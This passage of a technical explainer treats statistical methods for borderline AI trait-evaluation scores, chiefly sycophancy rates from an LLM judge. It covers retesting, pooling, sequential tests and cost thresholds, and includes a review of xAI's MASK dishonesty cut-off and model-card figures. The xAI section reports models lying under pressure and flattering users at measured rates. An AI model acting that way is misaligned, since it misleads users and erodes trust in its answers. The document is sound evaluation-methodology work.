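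Moving the centre of the band solves this. With this judge, the observed-rate formula converts a true rate of 10% to an observed rate of 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.04 × 0.90 = 12.6%. The SEM at that rate is 3.3 points, so the band for 100 rollouts should run from 7.1% to 18.1%. The observed 12% is now slightly below the centre instead of above it.

This only works if the developer knows the judge's error rates. In the invented example, with 2 false positives among 50 labelled non-cases, the false positive rate could be from 1.1% to 13.5%. Even if the sensitivity is exactly 0.90, the centre of the band could then be from 10.0% to 21.2%. If the judge flagged 20 of 500 labelled non-cases instead, the range for the centre would narrow to 11.3% to 14.5%. With 100 rollouts, sampling error would then again be the larger source of uncertainty.

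## When does testing again settle a borderline score?

In the running example, the observed rate of 12% is inside the confidence band, so the developer may want to test the model again. A new run can correct chance error in the first score, but it will repeat any error caused by something the two runs share.

### What averaging removes

The error in each run has a part that is the same in every run, such as the effect of using one particular system prompt, and a part that varies. If a developer averages k runs, the variance of the error is

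shared variance + run variance / k

Averaging k runs leaves the shared part of the error unchanged. The varying parts are independent, so their sum has a variance of k × run variance. Dividing the sum by k divides its variance by k², which leaves run variance / k. More runs reduce only this term, so the standard error of the average cannot fall below the square root of the shared variance.

Which errors the tests share depends on what the developer repeats. In the earlier invented example, the model has a true rate of 12%. A suite of 100 new rollouts has a variance of 10.6, including 2 from judge noise, and the choice of system prompt adds another 4.

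| What the developer repeats (invented) | Error with one run | Error with five runs | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading of the same 100 transcripts | 3.8 points | 3.6 points | 3.5 points |
| The suite, with new scenarios but the same system prompt | 3.8 points | 2.5 points | 2.0 points |
| The suite, with new scenarios and a new system prompt | 3.8 points | 1.7 points | 0 |

Having the judge grade the old transcripts five times makes the overall score barely more precise, though it can make the verdict on a single borderline transcript more consistent, as Yagubyan's vote counts showed. None of these figures includes judge bias.

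A developer should therefore choose the kind of repeat that targets the largest error.

| Kind of repeat | Error it reduces | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The same judge regrades the transcripts | Judge noise | Chance in the conversations, choice of scenarios, wording, judge bias |
| New rollouts of the same scenarios | Judge noise and chance in the conversations | Choice of scenarios, wording, judge bias |
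| New rollouts of new scenarios | The above and the choice of scenarios | Wording, judge bias |
| New rollouts with other system prompts | The effect of one system prompt | Judge bias |
| Regrading with reworded judge instructions | The effect of one set of instructions | Chance in the conversations, any bias that all the wordings produce |
| Another judge grades the same transcripts | Bias peculiar to the original judge | Chance in the conversations, bias that both judges share |
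| A human reader grades the same transcripts | Bias that language-model judges share | Chance in the conversations, the reader's own errors, ambiguity in the rubric |

If the developer suspects that the judge is scoring courtesy as sycophancy, someone who reads the 12 flagged transcripts may find the problem in an afternoon.

### How a retest rule can change the verdict

Suppose a developer lets a model take the test up to three times and accepts the first pass. A model with a true rate of 12% should fail, but it passes a single 100-rollout run 33% of the time. Its chance of failing all three runs is 0.67³, or about 30%, so its chance of passing at least one is about 70%.

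The next table compares this rule with some alternatives. The true rates are invented, and each run has 100 independent rollouts.

| Rule | Passes with a true rate of 8% | Passes with a true rate of 12% | Passes with a true rate of 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 82% | 33% | 10% |
| Up to three runs, one pass is enough | 99% | 70% | 27% |
| Three runs, two must pass | 92% | 26% | 3% |
| Three runs, all must pass | 56% | 4% | 0% |
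| Three runs pooled, at most 30 cases in 300 | 91% | 16% | 1% |

Requiring three passes is biased in the other direction, since a model at 8% fails almost half the time. Pooling the runs balances the two kinds of error better. It also makes fewer errors than a majority vote on the model at 12%, because a vote counts a run with 11 cases the same as one with 20.

Pooling works properly only if the developer fixes the number of runs in advance. Suppose the developer retests only the models that fail their first run, then pools the two runs. A model at 12% then passes 39% of the time. If every model had 200 rollouts from the start, that model would pass 23% of the time. The conditional rule raises the pass rate because it lets unlucky models recover but never retests those that passed by luck.

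### Regression to the mean

Retesting only the failures also makes models appear to improve. In the earlier invented group, where 50 models have a true rate of 9% and 50 have a true rate of 12%, about 48 fail their first run, with an average score of 13.4%. If the developer reruns the suite without changing the models, those 48 will average 11.1%, and about 21 will pass.

Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A model is more likely to fail when its random error is positive, so the models that fail have, on average, scored above their true rates. Their errors in the next run average zero, so their average score falls. If the developer had retrained the 48 models between the two runs with a method that had no effect, the retraining would still have seemed to cut sycophancy by more than two points.

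To avoid this, the developer can measure the effect of retraining by comparing a new run on the old model with one on the retrained model, ignoring the run that triggered the retraining. To judge an unchanged model, the developer can give every model the same number of runs and pool all of each model's runs. High and low errors then have an equal chance of entering the result.

### When can a developer discard a failing run?

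Drug manufacturers have the same incentive to retest when a batch fails a laboratory check. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) recommends that the laboratory first look for a mistake, for example by checking the calculations and instruments and re-examining the retained sample. If it finds clear evidence of one, it should invalidate the result. Otherwise, the manufacturer should begin a full investigation under a predefined procedure, and should blame the laboratory only if that investigation establishes a cause there.

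The guidance isn't binding, but it is a sensible model for AI evaluation. A developer can discard a run because, for example, a software fault cut 30 conversations short, but not just because the score is surprisingly high. The developer should also look for faults in passing runs, since checking only failing runs can remove only failing results.

### Repeating a test or confirming it by another method

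Careful repeat testing can still leave a borderline score unsettled. Detect-TB, a Brazilian test, looks for the DNA of tuberculosis bacteria in a patient's sputum and gives a light absorbance reading. Readings above 0.275 count as positive, and readings from 0.250 to 0.275 form a grey zone. In *Performance of a molecular assay to detect Mycobacterium tuberculosis complex DNA*, Verza, Schmid and colleagues (2017) tested 302 samples, and three fell in the grey zone. The researchers repeated the test on all three, got inconclusive results again, and left them out of the analysis.

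Other methods did give an answer for all three patients, whom the study's results table lists as negative by microscopy and culture and as free of tuberculosis by clinical criteria. Culture takes about 30 days, compared with two for Detect-TB, so it is a poor choice for testing every patient but a reasonable one for testing 1% of them. Three samples are too few to show that grey-zone readings usually come from patients without tuberculosis.

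A transcript that gets a 6 every time is like these samples. If a developer wants to know whether it is sycophantic, having a person read it carefully is more likely to help than grading it again.

A second method has its own errors, however. Li, Huang and colleagues (2017), in *Cut-off optimization for 13C-urea breath test in a community-based trial*, studied a breath test for *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium that raises the risk of cancer. Their data came from a trial that enrolled 184,786 residents of a Chinese county, so even a small share of borderline results would affect many people. They set the cut-off at 3.8 and treated scores from 2.5 to 4.0 as a grey zone.

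Li and colleagues gave a blood test to 2,113 people in this zone and found antibodies in 69.5% of them. Even among those below 3.8, whom the breath test would classify as uninfected, 65.5% had antibodies. The researchers conclude that people in the zone need a second test.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the blood test can't show for certain who was infected. Antibodies can remain for years after an infection clears, so some positive results probably reflect past infections. In a separate group of 300 people who had a biopsy, the blood test was positive for 18 of the 99 without the bacterium. The best confirmatory test would be accurate for people with borderline scores, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that few of the 300 had scores near the cut-off.

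### Two tests in series and in parallel

A developer can combine two tests in series, so that a transcript counts as a case only if both flag it, or in parallel, so that one flag is enough. If the tests make independent errors, their combined accuracy can be calculated from each test's sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) by multiplying probabilities.

| Combination | Sensitivity | Specificity |
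|---|---|---|
| Series: both must flag | Se₁ × Se₂ | 1 − (1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂) |
| Parallel: either may flag | 1 − (1 − Se₁)(1 − Se₂) | Sp₁ × Sp₂ |

Testing in series, where a case must test positive on both tests to be detected, raises specificity because a non-case becomes a false positive only if both tests are wrong. It lowers sensitivity because either test can miss a case. Testing in parallel, where one positive result is enough, raises sensitivity and lowers specificity.

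The 300 people with biopsies show this in real data. The figures for the combinations come from cross-referencing Li and colleagues' published counts.

| Rule | Infected people flagged (of 201) | Uninfected people cleared (of 99) |
|---|---|---|
| Breath test alone | 190 | 92 |
| Blood test alone | 197 | 81 |
| Series | 187 | 99 |
| Parallel | 200 | 74 |

The breath test wrongly flagged 7 people and the blood test wrongly flagged 18, but nobody was in both groups. If the errors had been independent, about one person would have been in both. The breath test detects an active infection while the blood test detects antibodies, which is probably why they didn't wrongly flag the same people.

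Two language-model judges are less likely to have this advantage. As Rao and Callison-Burch found, such judges often repeat each other's errors. If two judges each wrongly flag a share f of non-cases, and those errors have a correlation of ρ, the share that both wrongly flag is

f² + ρf(1 − f)

Suppose both judges have the invented sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.96, so the false-positive rate f is 0.04. If their errors are independent, both judges wrongly flag the same 0.16% of non-cases. A correlation of 0.5 between their errors raises this to 2.1%, 13 times as many. The next table applies the same correlation to cases and non-cases.

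| Rule (invented) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Average observed rate when the true rate is 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 90% | 96% | 10.9% |
| Series, independent errors | 81% | 99.8% | 6.6% |
| Series, correlation 0.5 | 86% | 97.9% | 8.8% |
| Parallel, independent errors | 99% | 92.2% | 15.1% |
| Parallel, correlation 0.5 | 95% | 94.1% | 13.0% |

Correlation makes both combinations behave more like a single judge. At a correlation of 1, the second judge adds nothing.

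Either combination also changes the observed rate that corresponds to the intervention cut-off. With two independent judges in series, a model with a true rate of 10% would have an average observed rate of 8.2%, so a developer who kept the limit on the observed rate at 10% would be too lenient.

Using the second test only on undecided results takes less work than using it on every transcript. In the invented set of 500 labelled transcripts, 62 scored 5 or 6. If human readers grade only those 62 and get 80% of them right, overall sensitivity is 91% and specificity is 94%. A single cut-off at 7 gives 77% sensitivity and 96% specificity, and a single cut-off at 5 gives 95% and 85%.

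### Why doctors repeat troponin tests

Emergency departments use both repetition and confirmation when a patient may be having a heart attack. Damaged heart muscle releases a protein called troponin into the blood. The European Society of Cardiology, or ESC, recommends in its 2023 guidelines that doctors measure troponin on arrival and again one or two hours later, then sort patients into three groups:

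- Rule-out, if the first level is very low, or if it is low and doesn't rise.
- Rule-in, if the first level is high or the level changes enough between tests.
- Observe, for everyone else.

The thresholds for ruling out a heart attack are meant to have a sensitivity of at least 99%, and those for ruling one in are meant to give positive results that are correct at least 70% of the time. Patients in the observe group should have a third troponin test at three hours, with or without an ultrasound scan of the heart. Many then have further imaging. The *2025 ACC AHA Guideline for Management of ACS*, from the two main US cardiology associations, also recommends repeating an inconclusive first test after one to two hours if it is a high-sensitivity test, or after three to six hours if it is an older, less sensitive one.

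*How to Approach Patients with Acute Chest Pain* uses Bayes' theorem to explain repeat testing. One negative result lowers the probability of a heart attack, and another lowers it further. The second test helps only to the extent that its result adds information. Two results that each have a likelihood ratio of 0.1 combine to 0.01 if they are independent, but if the second always matches the first, the combined ratio is still 0.1.

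A second troponin test adds information because levels usually rise or fall for hours after a heart attack, whereas chronic heart or kidney disease tends to keep them steadily high. Doctors who repeat the test are measuring a change in the patient as well as reducing random error. A model with fixed weights doesn't change between runs, so a developer who retests it only reduces random error.

Without such a change, repeating the test may not settle the diagnosis. *Clinical Gray Zones of Cardiac Troponin Interpretation in the Emergency Department* (Mair, 2026) describes a 60-year-old man who had had chest pain the day before. His troponin was 60 ng/L on arrival and 61 two hours later, compared with an upper limit of normal of 14. These nearly identical results could have come from chronic damage or from a heart problem whose troponin release had levelled off. Doctors examined his arteries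 directly and found a ruptured plaque and a clot.

The share of patients in the observe group depends heavily on who takes the test. In *Identification of patients with suspected NSTE-ACS in the observe zone*, the group contained 961 of 4,413 patients, or 22%, and 7.2% of those 961 turned out to have had a heart attack. Mair puts the share at about half in ordinary emergency departments, where patients are older and more often have chronic disease. Developers who use one set of models to estimate how much confirmatory testing they will need may likewise find that another set has many more borderline results.

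### Adding rollouts until the evidence is strong enough

Running all 300 planned rollouts is wasteful if the first 100 already show that a model is far from the cut-off. Sequential testing lets the developer stop early without the bias that a careless retest rule introduces. The best-known method is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed for industrial quality control in the 1940s.

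The developer chooses one rate that should pass and one that should fail. With a cut-off of 10%, these might be 8% and 12% (invented numbers). After each rollout, they update the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far if the true rate is 12%, divided by their probability if it is 8%. A sycophantic rollout multiplies the ratio by 0.12 / 0.08 = 1.5. Any other rollout multiplies it by 0.88 / 0.92 = 0.957.

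Wald's bounds determine when to stop:

- Fail the model when the ratio reaches (1 − β) / α.
- Pass the model when the ratio falls to β / (1 − α).
- Otherwise, run another rollout.

Here α is the accepted chance of failing a model at 8%, and β is the accepted chance of passing a model at 12%. If both are 5%, the bounds are 19 and 1/19. These formulas are approximate because the ratio usually overshoots a bound slightly.

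With 12 cases in 100 rollouts, the ratio is 1.5¹² × 0.957⁸⁸, or about 2.6. The results are 2.6 times as probable at 12% as at 8%, which is far from the 19 needed to fail the model. The developer can convert the bounds into case counts before starting:

| Rollouts so far (invented) | Pass with at most | Fail with at least |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 cases | 17 cases |
| 200 | 13 cases | 27 cases |
| 300 | 23 cases | 37 cases |
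| 400 | 32 cases | 47 cases |

If the observed rate of sycophantic rollouts stayed at 12%, the model would fail after about 310 rollouts. A model with none would pass after 67 rollouts.

A fixed-size test would need about 600 rollouts to limit both errors to 5%. The sequential test needs an average of roughly 300 for a model at 8% or 12%, and fewer than 100 for a model at 2% or 20%. Models close to 10% take longest, at about 500 on average, and some tests run much longer. The test eventually reaches a verdict on such a model, but the two verdicts are nearly equally likely. A developer can set a maximum number of rollouts in advance and leave the model undecided if the test reaches neither bound by then.

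Wald's test accounts only for chance variation between independent rollouts. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.96, both invented figures. A model with a true rate of 8% then has an average observed rate of 10.9%, and the sequential test fails it about 80% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Running every rollout under one system prompt causes a similar problem.

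### Why ordinary intervals don't allow repeated checks

An ordinary 95% interval has a 5% error rate for one check at a planned sample size. If a developer recalculates the interval after every batch of rollouts and stops when it no longer contains the cut-off, each extra check raises the error rate, because random variation could push the interval past the cut-off and end the testing.

Suppose a model's true rate is exactly at the cut-off. By the normal approximation, the interval will exclude the cut-off at least once in 14% of tests with five equally spaced checks, and in 19% of tests with ten.

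*Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) measured how repeated checking affects model rankings. In simulations with six equally good models and 200 checks, ordinary methods with a nominal error rate of 5% wrongly found differences between the models in 30% to 51% of runs. A method designed for continuous checking did so in 1.6%.

One solution is to plan the number of checks in advance and use a wider interval at each. This method, called group sequential testing, comes from clinical trials, and Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) adapted it to AI evaluation in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*. They use the Pocock approach, which sets the interval's width at the same multiple of the standard error at every check. For five checks with an overall error rate of 5%, the interval extends 2.41 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96. One of their stopping rules ends a test once a model's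 score is confidently above or below a chosen threshold, which is what a developer with an intervention cut-off needs.

Arviv and colleagues report an 80% reduction in cost on a leaderboard of 206 vision-language models, but they used a different rule, which stops testing when the interval narrows to 2.5 points on each side of the score. The figure shows how much a developer can save by accepting a less precise score. An interval that wide would not settle the score of a model two points from its cut-off.

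Borderline models can also need more testing than the average for a whole group suggests. *Rank Confidence Sequences* needed 6.2% of the full evaluation to determine which of 395 language models belonged in the top three on the knowledge test MMLU, because most models were far from third place. When run on only the twenty highest-scoring models, the same method needed 31% of their full evaluation.

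Developers who don't want to plan their checks can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true value with, say, 95% probability. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends this for evaluators who want to check the uncertainty after every question and stop when it is small enough.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which tests claims about the internal workings of models, gives a simple version. After n observations between 0 and 1, the interval extends on each side of the average by

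√(ln(2/δₙ) / 2n), where δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

Here δ is the total chance of error, and δₙ is the part of it assigned to the nth check. The sum of 1/n² over all n is π²/6, so the δₙ add up to δ even if the developer never stops checking.

This guarantee requires many rollouts near a low cut-off. With δ at 5%, the interval extends 26 points on each side after 100 rollouts and 9.5 points after 1,000. If the observed rate stayed at 12%, the developer would need about 31,000 rollouts to exclude 10%. The formula is so conservative partly because it ignores that yes-or-no results vary less when the rate is low. Wald's test needs far fewer rollouts here because the developer specifies two rates to distinguish and accepts weaker guarantees for models whose rates fall between them.

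Evaluators often draw their questions from a fixed pool, which limits how precise a score can get under any stopping rule. *CELEUS* (2026) divides the allowed error into two parts, one for the questions in the pool that the model hasn't yet answered and one for the difference between the pool and the wider population of questions it represents. Testing more of the pool reduces only the first part. A developer that has already used all 500 of its sycophancy scenarios needs new ones to estimate the model's general behavior more precisely.

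## What should be done while a score stays in the zone?

A developer can run out of time or money before a score leaves its grey zone or confidence band. They still have to release the model, retrain it or hold it back, and any of these could be a mistake. To choose, they can estimate how likely the model is to be over the intervention cut-off, then consider how much harm it would do to intervene unnecessarily or to fail to intervene when they should.

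### When to intervene without more testing

Let q be the probability that the model's true rate is above the cut-off. If the developer passes the model, there is a probability q that they have missed a real problem, so the expected cost is q × C(missed). If they intervene, there is a probability 1 − q that the model didn't need it, so the expected cost is (1 − q) × C(unneeded). Intervening is cheaper when

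q > C(unneeded) / (C(unneeded) + C(missed))

Suppose an unneeded retraining causes a loss of 1 unit and a missed problem causes a loss of 4 (these losses, and all those in the examples below, are invented). The developer should then retrain if the probability that the model has the problem is above 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2. If that probability is 0.25, passing the model loses 1.0 units on average and retraining it loses 0.75, so the developer should retrain even though the model is probably fine. If the two errors cause equal losses, the threshold is 0.5.

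The rule counts every miss as equally harmful, although a model with a true rate of 10.1% does hardly more harm than one at 9.9%. When most of the probability above the cut-off is just above it, the rule therefore overstates the benefit of intervening. A developer can correct for this by assigning more harm to a miss the further the true rate is above the cut-off.

### When another test is worth its cost

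Doctors face the same decision, but they also have a third option, which is to test before deciding whether to treat. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two probabilities of disease that separate the three options. The doctor should withhold treatment below the "testing threshold", treat without testing above the "test-treatment threshold", and test only between the two.

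For a model, the cost of a test, r, includes computing, human readers' time and any delay. If the test would reveal the truth, the developer pays r and avoids both errors. That is cheaper than passing the model when r is less than q × C(missed), and cheaper than intervening when r is less than (1 − q) × C(unneeded). Testing therefore pays when

r / C(missed) < q < 1 − r / C(unneeded)

If a miss has a loss of 4, an unneeded intervention 1 and the test 0.2, testing is worthwhile when the probability that intervention is needed is between 0.05 and 0.8. A higher loss for the test narrows this range. At 0.8, both limits meet at 0.2, so testing is never better than deciding without it.

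Computer scientists reached the same rule in work on pattern recognition. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, studied systems that may decline to classify an input. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* explains that the best strategy is to abstain when even the better verdict has a higher expected loss than abstaining. Here the better verdict's expected loss is the smaller of 4q and 1 − q, which exceeds the 0.2 loss from abstaining over the same range of probabilities, 0.05 to 0.8.

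Real tests make mistakes. If models over the cut-off count as cases, and the test has a sensitivity of Se and a specificity of Sp, adding the cost of its errors to r gives new limits:

- Lower limit: (r + (1 − Sp) × C(unneeded)) / (Se × C(missed) + (1 − Sp) × C(unneeded))
- Upper limit: (Sp × C(unneeded) − r) / (Sp × C(unneeded) + (1 − Se) × C(missed))

| Sensitivity and specificity of the test (invented) | Testing pays when q is between |
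|---|---|
| 100% | 5% and 80% |
| 90% | 8% and 54% |
| 80% | 12% and 38% |
| 70% | 16% and 26% |
| 62.5% or less | Never |

The upper limit falls faster because a wrong pass is four times as bad as a wrong fail. When the model is probably over the cut-off, a pass from an unreliable test isn't reassuring enough to change the decision.

Repeating a small suite is one of these unreliable tests. A model with a true rate of 12% fails a 100-rollout run about 67% of the time, and one with a true rate of 8% passes about 82% of the time. If those were the only two possible rates, another run at a cost of 0.2 would be worthwhile only when q was between 13% and 29%. The calculation also assumes that the new test doesn't repeat the first one's errors, which is optimistic if both use the same judge.

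### What to do with the model in the meantime

The developer needs a default action while testing continues. Medical researchers haven't agreed on one for inconclusive results. Landsheer cites a review of 120 studies of a heart scan, only 26 of which reported enough detail to show how researchers handled scans they couldn't evaluate. In some of the 26, these scans were counted as positive, and in others as negative. A doctor can also wait and monitor the patient, which Landsheer recommends considering when a wrong decision could do serious harm.

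A developer has similar choices. They can treat the model as failing and hold it back, treat it as passing and release it, or take a limited, reversible measure, such as releasing it to a small group of customers and monitoring its replies. The next table gives invented costs for a few weeks of waiting.

| Default action | Cost if the model should pass (invented) | Cost if the model should fail (invented) | Who bears most of the cost |
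|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the model back | 0.10 | 0 | The developer, and customers who have to wait |
| Release it to everyone | 0 | 0.40 | Users who get flattery instead of correction, and people affected by their decisions |
| Release it to a small group | 0.03 | 0.10 | The developer, customers outside the group, and the users inside it |

With these losses, the limited release has the lowest expected loss when q is between about 9% and 41%. The developer should release the model to everyone if q is below that range and hold it back if q is above it.

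van Wijk and colleagues recommend this kind of graduated response for their workplace questionnaire, partly because a rigid cut-off is a poor fit when someone's answers vary with their circumstances. But a limited measure only helps if the developer can undo it. They can withdraw a model that runs on their own servers, but they can't recall one whose weights people have already downloaded.

The last column of the table matters because developers choose how much weight the rule gives each kind of error, while users bear most of the harm from a miss. If a developer counts only a quarter of that harm, C(missed) falls from 4 to 1 and the threshold for intervening rises from 20% to 50%.

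### What AI developers do now

Published safety policies mostly set thresholds for dangerous capabilities rather than traits. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies and lists such thresholds as a common element.

One company in METR's comparison, xAI, did publish a numerical cut-off for a trait. Its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 made deployment conditional on a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark of 1,000 questions that tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when under pressure to lie (xAI, 2025). *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophic misalignment. A better rule for borderline scores wouldn't answer that objection, because it concerns the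 choice of test.

Three models that xAI released in 2025 show how the cut-off worked in practice:

- Grok Code Fast 1 scored 71.9%, far over the limit. In xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), the company compared this with the rate for Grok 4 but didn't mention the limit. It argued that the result wasn't a serious concern because the model was for coding and few people were likely to use it as a general assistant.
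- Grok 4 Fast scored 47% with reasoning and 63% without it, according to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025). Adding an instruction to be truthful lowered the rates to 21% and 54%. The model therefore met the limit in one mode and missed it in the other, with or without the instruction.
- Grok 4.1 scored 49% with reasoning and 46% without it. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives no margin of error for either figure. It also reports sycophancy rates of 19% and 23%, up from 7% for Grok 4, with no cut-off for them.

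The 49% is a real borderline score. If we treat the 1,000 questions as independent draws, the SEM at 50% is 1.6 points, and a band of 1.645 SEMs on each side runs from 47.4% to 52.6%. That puts 49% inside the band and 46% below it. If every true rate was equally likely beforehand, a score of 49% leaves about a 26% chance that the true rate is over 50%. With the invented penalties of 4 and 1, that would be enough to require intervention, though xAI may weigh them differently.

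xAI (2025) kept the limit in the December version of its framework but included no rule for scores close to it. The company wrote that the expected benefits of some releases might outweigh the risks that a benchmark identifies. It also described "tiered availability", in which only trusted partners or government agencies get a model's full functionality. This could serve as a limited measure for a borderline model, but xAI didn't link it to borderline scores.

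The next version took effect in June 2026, and its section on accepting risk gives no numerical limit for MASK or any other trait test. Instead, xAI (2026) promises a "margin of security" and an overall judgement that considers how reliable the evaluations were. If the company isn't satisfied, it may restrict access or repeat the risk assessment. This is closer to a policy for uncertain results, but outsiders can't check whether xAI has followed it because the size of the margin isn't stated.

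The test has changed too. By April 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) used a modified version of MASK. In August, xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reported a dishonesty rate of 1.90% on a version that no longer counts obvious role-playing as lying, and a sycophancy rate of 0.04%. It gave no cut-off for either. xAI corrected the MASK result five days after publishing the card. The 1.90% can't be compared with Grok 4.1's 49%, and a limit of 50% would mean something different on the new version. A developer who changes the grading rule has to set the cut-off and the band again.

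### Do two cut-offs just create two sharp edges?

Even with two cut-offs, a model's score can fall on either side of one by chance. But crossing a cut-off then has milder consequences, because it leads to a further test instead of the opposite verdict. With a single 10% cut-off and 100 rollouts, two runs on a model with a true rate of 12% give opposite verdicts 44% of the time. With a grey zone from 5.1% to 14.9%, they do so only about 1% of the time.

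The cost rule gives the same answer. When q is 20%, passing and intervening each have an expected cost of 0.8, while a perfect test costs 0.2. The new edges are at 5%, where passing also has an expected cost of 0.2, and at 80%, where intervening does.

This advantage disappears if every undecided model gets the same verdict. A developer who always releases models that score inside the band has raised the cut-off from 10% to 14.9%.

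### Does a zone invite discretion and delay?

A developer who wants to release a model could leave its status undecided for months, especially if customers can use the model in the meantime. Holding the model back until the tests are finished removes the incentive to delay, because the developer then gains from finishing them quickly.

A single cut-off also leaves developers discretion. xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 even though it scored more than 20 points over the company's limit. To restrain that discretion, a developer should commit to terms that others can check: a maximum number of tests, a deadline, and a rule for what happens if the score is still in the zone by then. If the developer makes an exception, it should publish it with the reason.

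### Isn't it enough to report a probability?

Developers should publish statements such as "there is an 80% chance that the true rate is above 10%", which are more informative than "undecided". But the probability alone doesn't determine what to do. The developer also has to weigh the consequences of passing the model, testing it further or intervening. This divides the probability scale into a range for each action, and the range for further testing is again a grey zone.

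The probability may also be wrong. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and abstentions when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed using separate thresholds for different classes instead. For a trait score, the probability depends on assumptions about the judge and about how common each true rate is, so two careful analysts can get very different probabilities from the same rollouts.

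### Deciding the running example

Suppose the developer in the running example ran 400 new rollouts across four system prompts and got 11.5%, which is still inside the band. The table shows how they could reach a decision and what they should have decided before the first run.

| Step | Fixed beforehand (invented) | Result (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. First run | 100 rollouts, a transcript cut-off of 7, an intervention cut-off of 10%, and a band of 4.1% to 15.9% that allows for the choice of prompt | 12%, undecided |
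| 2. Default action | The costs of waiting | A 71% chance of being over the cut-off, so the developer holds the model back |
| 3. Follow-up | One follow-up only, with 400 rollouts, four named prompts and a band of 7.0% to 13.0% | 11.5%, undecided |
| 4. Judge check | Which of the new transcripts people will label, and how to correct the rate if the judge is biased | No correction needed |
| 5. Decision | Costs of 4 and 1, the assumption about true rates, and a deadline | An 80% chance of being over the cut-off, so the developer retrains the model |

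The calculations treat every true rate as equally likely before testing. In the last step, the observed rate is 1.5 points above the cut-off and the SEM is 1.8 points, so q = Φ(1.5 / 1.8), or about 80%. This is far above the 20% threshold at which intervention starts to have the lower expected loss. Including the first run would raise q to about 84%.

The follow-up was worth running even though it didn't change the decision. After the first run, there was about a 15% chance that the follow-up would make a pass the choice with the lower expected loss. It reduced the expected loss by about 0.10 units, while running 400 automated rollouts might add 0.02 units. A further 400 rollouts with four new prompts would have only about a 2% chance of changing the decision, so the developer should stop testing.

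Other assumptions would give a different probability. The next table includes the invented judge, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.96, and a developer whose earlier models had true rates averaging 6% with an SD of 2 points.

| Judge (invented) | True rates considered likely beforehand (invented) | Chance that the true rate is above 10% | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | All equally | 80% | Retrain |
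| Unbiased | Similar to earlier models | 24% | Retrain |
| Sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.96 | All equally | 27% | Retrain |
| Sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.96 | Similar to earlier models | 3% | Pass |

Retraining is the better choice in three of the four cases because a miss is so much worse than an unneeded intervention. If the two errors were equally bad, retraining would be better only in the first case. A developer who chose the assumptions after seeing the 11.5% could justify either decision, so the plan has to specify how the developer will estimate the judge's error rates and which earlier models, if any, will count as similar.
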